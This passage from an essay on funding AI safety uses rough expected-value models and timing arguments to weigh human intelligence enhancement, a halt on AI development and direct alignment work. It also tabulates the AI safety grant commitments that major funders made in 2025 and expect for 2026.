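The gain is largest when the yearly chance of catastrophe is about 2%. If the chance is lower, humanity would probably reach year 50 anyway, and if it is much higher, humanity would probably not reach year 40. Benson-Tilsen considers 10% a year an extremely aggressive assumption, since it gives even odds of catastrophe within seven years. He still thinks a gain of one percentage point is very valuable, because it could save everyone alive and everyone who might live later.

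Many of the forecasts for late 2026 are more aggressive than that. At a steady 25% a year, the gain falls to about a thousandth of a percentage point. But a steady 25% is a strange thing to believe for 50 years. If eight years passed without a catastrophe, the likely explanation would be that powerful AI was harder to build than people had thought, or that governments had stopped it. Either way, the yearly chance should then be lower. With 25% a year for eight years and 5% afterwards, the gain is

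0.75⁸ × (0.95³² − 0.95⁴²) ≈ 0.8%

So even someone who expects catastrophe within a few years can get almost a full point, about 800 times what they would get at a steady 25%. All of it comes from the 10% chance of getting through the first eight years.

The calculation makes other generous assumptions. It treats the arrival of powerful AI as a catastrophe, although AI might turn out well without help from enhanced people. It also assumes that enhancement removes the danger as soon as it is ready, and that funding can bring it forward by ten years. It leaves out the ways enhancement might increase the danger from AI, which Benson-Tilsen himself describes in *HIA and X-risk part 2*.

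Suppose instead that powerful AI would end in catastrophe half the time, that enhancement has a 30% chance of preventing it, and that a grant gains one year. With the falling yearly chance, the grant then lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.015 percentage points. Christiano estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would lower takeover risk from 20% to 19.6%, a reduction about 27 times as large. Both figures are very rough, and Christiano was judging his own project. But on these assumptions, the extra year of enhancement is the better use of money only if it costs less than a twenty-seventh as much as ARC's work.

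### Funding a slow route and a halt together

The chance of reaching year 40 is 1.5% if the yearly risk is 10%, and 67% if it is 1%. Slow routes are therefore worth much more if somebody else secures a halt. A halt is also worth more if somebody is working on a slow route, because even a small yearly risk adds up to a catastrophe if it continues for long enough. The next table gives the chance of surviving for 200 years, assuming that a halt lowers the yearly risk from 10% to 1% and that a finished solution eliminates the risk.

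| | No halt | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting solution | practically zero | 13% |
| Lasting solution in year 40 | 1.5% | 67% |

The solution adds 1.5 percentage points without a halt and 54 with one. The halt adds 13 points if nobody finds a solution and 65 if somebody does. A donor who gives only to enhancement relies on other donors to fund the political work needed for a halt, and a donor who gives only to campaigns for a halt relies on others to find a way to end the halt safely.

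One objection is that the donor is relying on two unlikely events. If a long enough halt has a 2% chance of happening, and enhancement would then have a 30% chance of solving the problem, the chance of both is 0.6%.

The two are partly connected, though. Governments might be more willing to agree to a halt if they could see how it would end. Benson-Tilsen also suggests that a believable way to get AI's promised benefits from abler people would weaken the case for building dangerous AI, but he doesn't expect a large effect. AI progress could also stall for technical reasons, which would provide time without a halt.

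These replies raise the 0.6% somewhat, but they don't make it large. A 1% yearly risk is also an optimistic assumption about the halt. Plan A gives its deal even odds of lasting ten years, which implies a yearly failure rate of nearly 7%. At that rate, a halt would have only a 6% chance of lasting 40 years. It seems right to spend more on making a halt possible than on any single slow route, because a durable halt would help them all. Monitoring equipment for data centres, for example, would help Plan A, a ten-year theory programme and enhancement. But work on the slow routes needs to begin before a halt is secure, because starting later would mean the halt has to last longer.

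### What to pay for now and what can wait

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) discusses when to do different kinds of work. Distant problems are hard to foresee, so early research on a particular danger often addresses the wrong danger or the wrong solution. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Work that changes a field's direction, improves people's skills or recruits more people is worth more the sooner it happens. An extra hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later.

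When Ord was writing, AI researchers typically expected human-level AI between 2040 and 2050, which left 25 to 35 years for a movement to grow. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, at 10–25% a year. At those rates, a community becomes 17 to 800 times as large in 30 years, but only 1.5 to 2.4 times as large in four years. Recruitment is therefore a much weaker reason to postpone direct work now than it was in 2014.

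Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued even then that funders might be neglecting the possibility of early AI. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra dollar is then worth half as much in a field that will receive twice as much money before its deadline. To compare work for AI within 20 years with work for AI 20 to 70 years away, he multiplied three ratios:

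value of early-AI work ÷ value of late-AI work = relative likelihood × relative relevance of today's work × (total effort on late AI ÷ total effort on early AI)

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated three ratios comparing early AI with late AI, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplied together, these make work for early AI about 3.3 times as valuable as work for late AI, even though the researchers thought early AI less than a quarter as likely. In a second model, where work done today attracts more work later, work for late AI was about one and a half times as valuable as work for early AI. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two results. He had only five to eight estimates for each ratio, and they varied enough to change which kind of work came out as more valuable.

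If someone now thinks early AI is four times as likely as late AI and keeps the other medians unchanged, the ratios become 60 and 12, so both models would favour early AI. But the other medians may well have changed. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt expected early AI to get less attention because people would have less time to work on it. If most of the money now goes to early AI, the same argument about diminishing returns supports funding the routes that donors neglect.

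Ord also considered work whose stages have to be done in order, which he compared to building a skyscraper one storey at a time. He felt least sure about this consideration, partly because the business examples he knew of needed only a couple of years' head start. Reprogenetics is a more extreme case because children take so long to grow up.

Serial time is a reason to fund slow routes early, but not necessarily to give them much money. If a laboratory does the next essential experiment in 2027 instead of 2032, every step that depends on it can happen five years sooner. Giving the laboratory ten times as much money won't make cells mature ten times as fast. The money also has to go to the slowest chain of steps. If scientists need ten years to make a healthy egg and five to improve the genetic scores, improving the scores faster won't bring the first birth any closer.

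A gene-editing founder couldn't raise $4 million for primate tests. These tests are a good candidate for an early grant because AI can't do them and later work depends on the results. They might also show that a method is unsafe before anyone spends hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

A donor can usually wait to pay for tracing neurons in brain images, writing routine software or checking long calculations. Suppose such a task would cost $10 million with human labour today and $100,000 with AI in 2029. Unless another step has to wait for the result, paying for it now wastes $9.9 million. A small early trial may still be worth funding now, because it may show which data the AI will need, and collecting those data could take years.

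Waiting to spend is also risky. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* modeled spending over time and concluded that funders should probably be spending more now. It listed the FTX Foundation among the important funders. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, went bankrupt in November 2022, and the money the foundation might have given later was lost.

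People and money may also be most useful over different periods. Forethought argues that experienced researchers and policymakers should mostly prepare for full automation of AI research by about 2027, because they can start work straight away. Funders may do more good by preparing for it to happen in 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well within a year or two. An extra eight years would give organisations time to grow and might let funders pay for large numbers of controlled AI researchers.

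Forethought calls this a rough research note, and published it before METR's findings moved many forecasts earlier. The note also compares how much a donor can achieve in each case without accounting for how likely each case is. A donor who puts a 60% chance on 2027 and 20% on 2035 should prepare mainly for 2027 unless the money would do more than three times as much good in the later case. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues for taking such uncertainty seriously, and says it matters most for how people divide the work. A single donor can specialise in one date, as long as other donors cover the other dates.

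### What funders paid for in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety, and its spending is rising very rapidly. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The next table combines these figures with estimates for other funders from *AI safety funder bulletin*.

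| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Including a few smaller funders, the bulletin's estimates for 2026 total nearly $1.8 billion, although this counts some money twice because funders give to one another. The bulletin doesn't count public programmes such as the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project or ARIA's Safeguarded AI. In a forum post, Charbel Raphael put the ARIA programme's budget at $74 million over four years.

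Most of the large grants suit a world with little time. Coefficient Giving set up a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years, and is giving Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. The research organisation FAR.AI raised over $30 million from several funders in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is nearly as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all its applicants that year.

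Theory gets less money, but funders do support it. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists much smaller sums for agent foundations: $140,000 for CORAL and $82,000 for ALTER, the two organisations where Kosoy works. These programmes might use another million dollars well, but money alone won't produce any ideas they are missing.

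The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, also supported work on slowing or stopping AI. It recommended $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, and $1,607,000 for MIRI. Most of MIRI's money was a promise to match other donations, which MIRI had to raise first. The fund recommended a total of $34.33 million in 2025, of which about $29 million was for AI and $2.5 million for biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

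Its closest grant to reprogenetics was probably $667,000 for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio. The Foresight Institute, which funds research itself, received $175,000. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned a separate round of $2–4 million for human self-enhancement, with results due by the end of November. The fund argues that enhancing intelligence could help people keep pace with AI. The round is open to technical research and to philosophical work on how people should use such technology. Even if the whole round went to raising intelligence, it would equal only about 0.1–0.2% of the bulletin's total for AI safety.

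These sums make Benson-Tilsen's point about neglect look strong, but Cotton-Barratt's formula depends on the total funding a field will receive before its deadline. Suppose AI safety gets $1.8 billion a year for four years, or $7.2 billion, and enhancement gets $3 million a year for 25 years, or $75 million. An extra dollar then does 96 times as much good in enhancement. If the experimental route is 30 times as likely to get the time it needs, the dollar still does about three times as much good in enhancement.

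If investors also put $50 million a year into reprogenetics because parents will pay for healthier children, enhancement would receive about $1.3 billion over the 25 years. An extra dollar for enhancement would then do only about a fifth as much good as one given to the experimental route. Benson-Tilsen expects demand from parents to drive the technology forward. That demand makes the technology more likely to succeed but weakens his claim that it needs charity. A donor considering enhancement should therefore find out which essential experiments private investors won't pay for.
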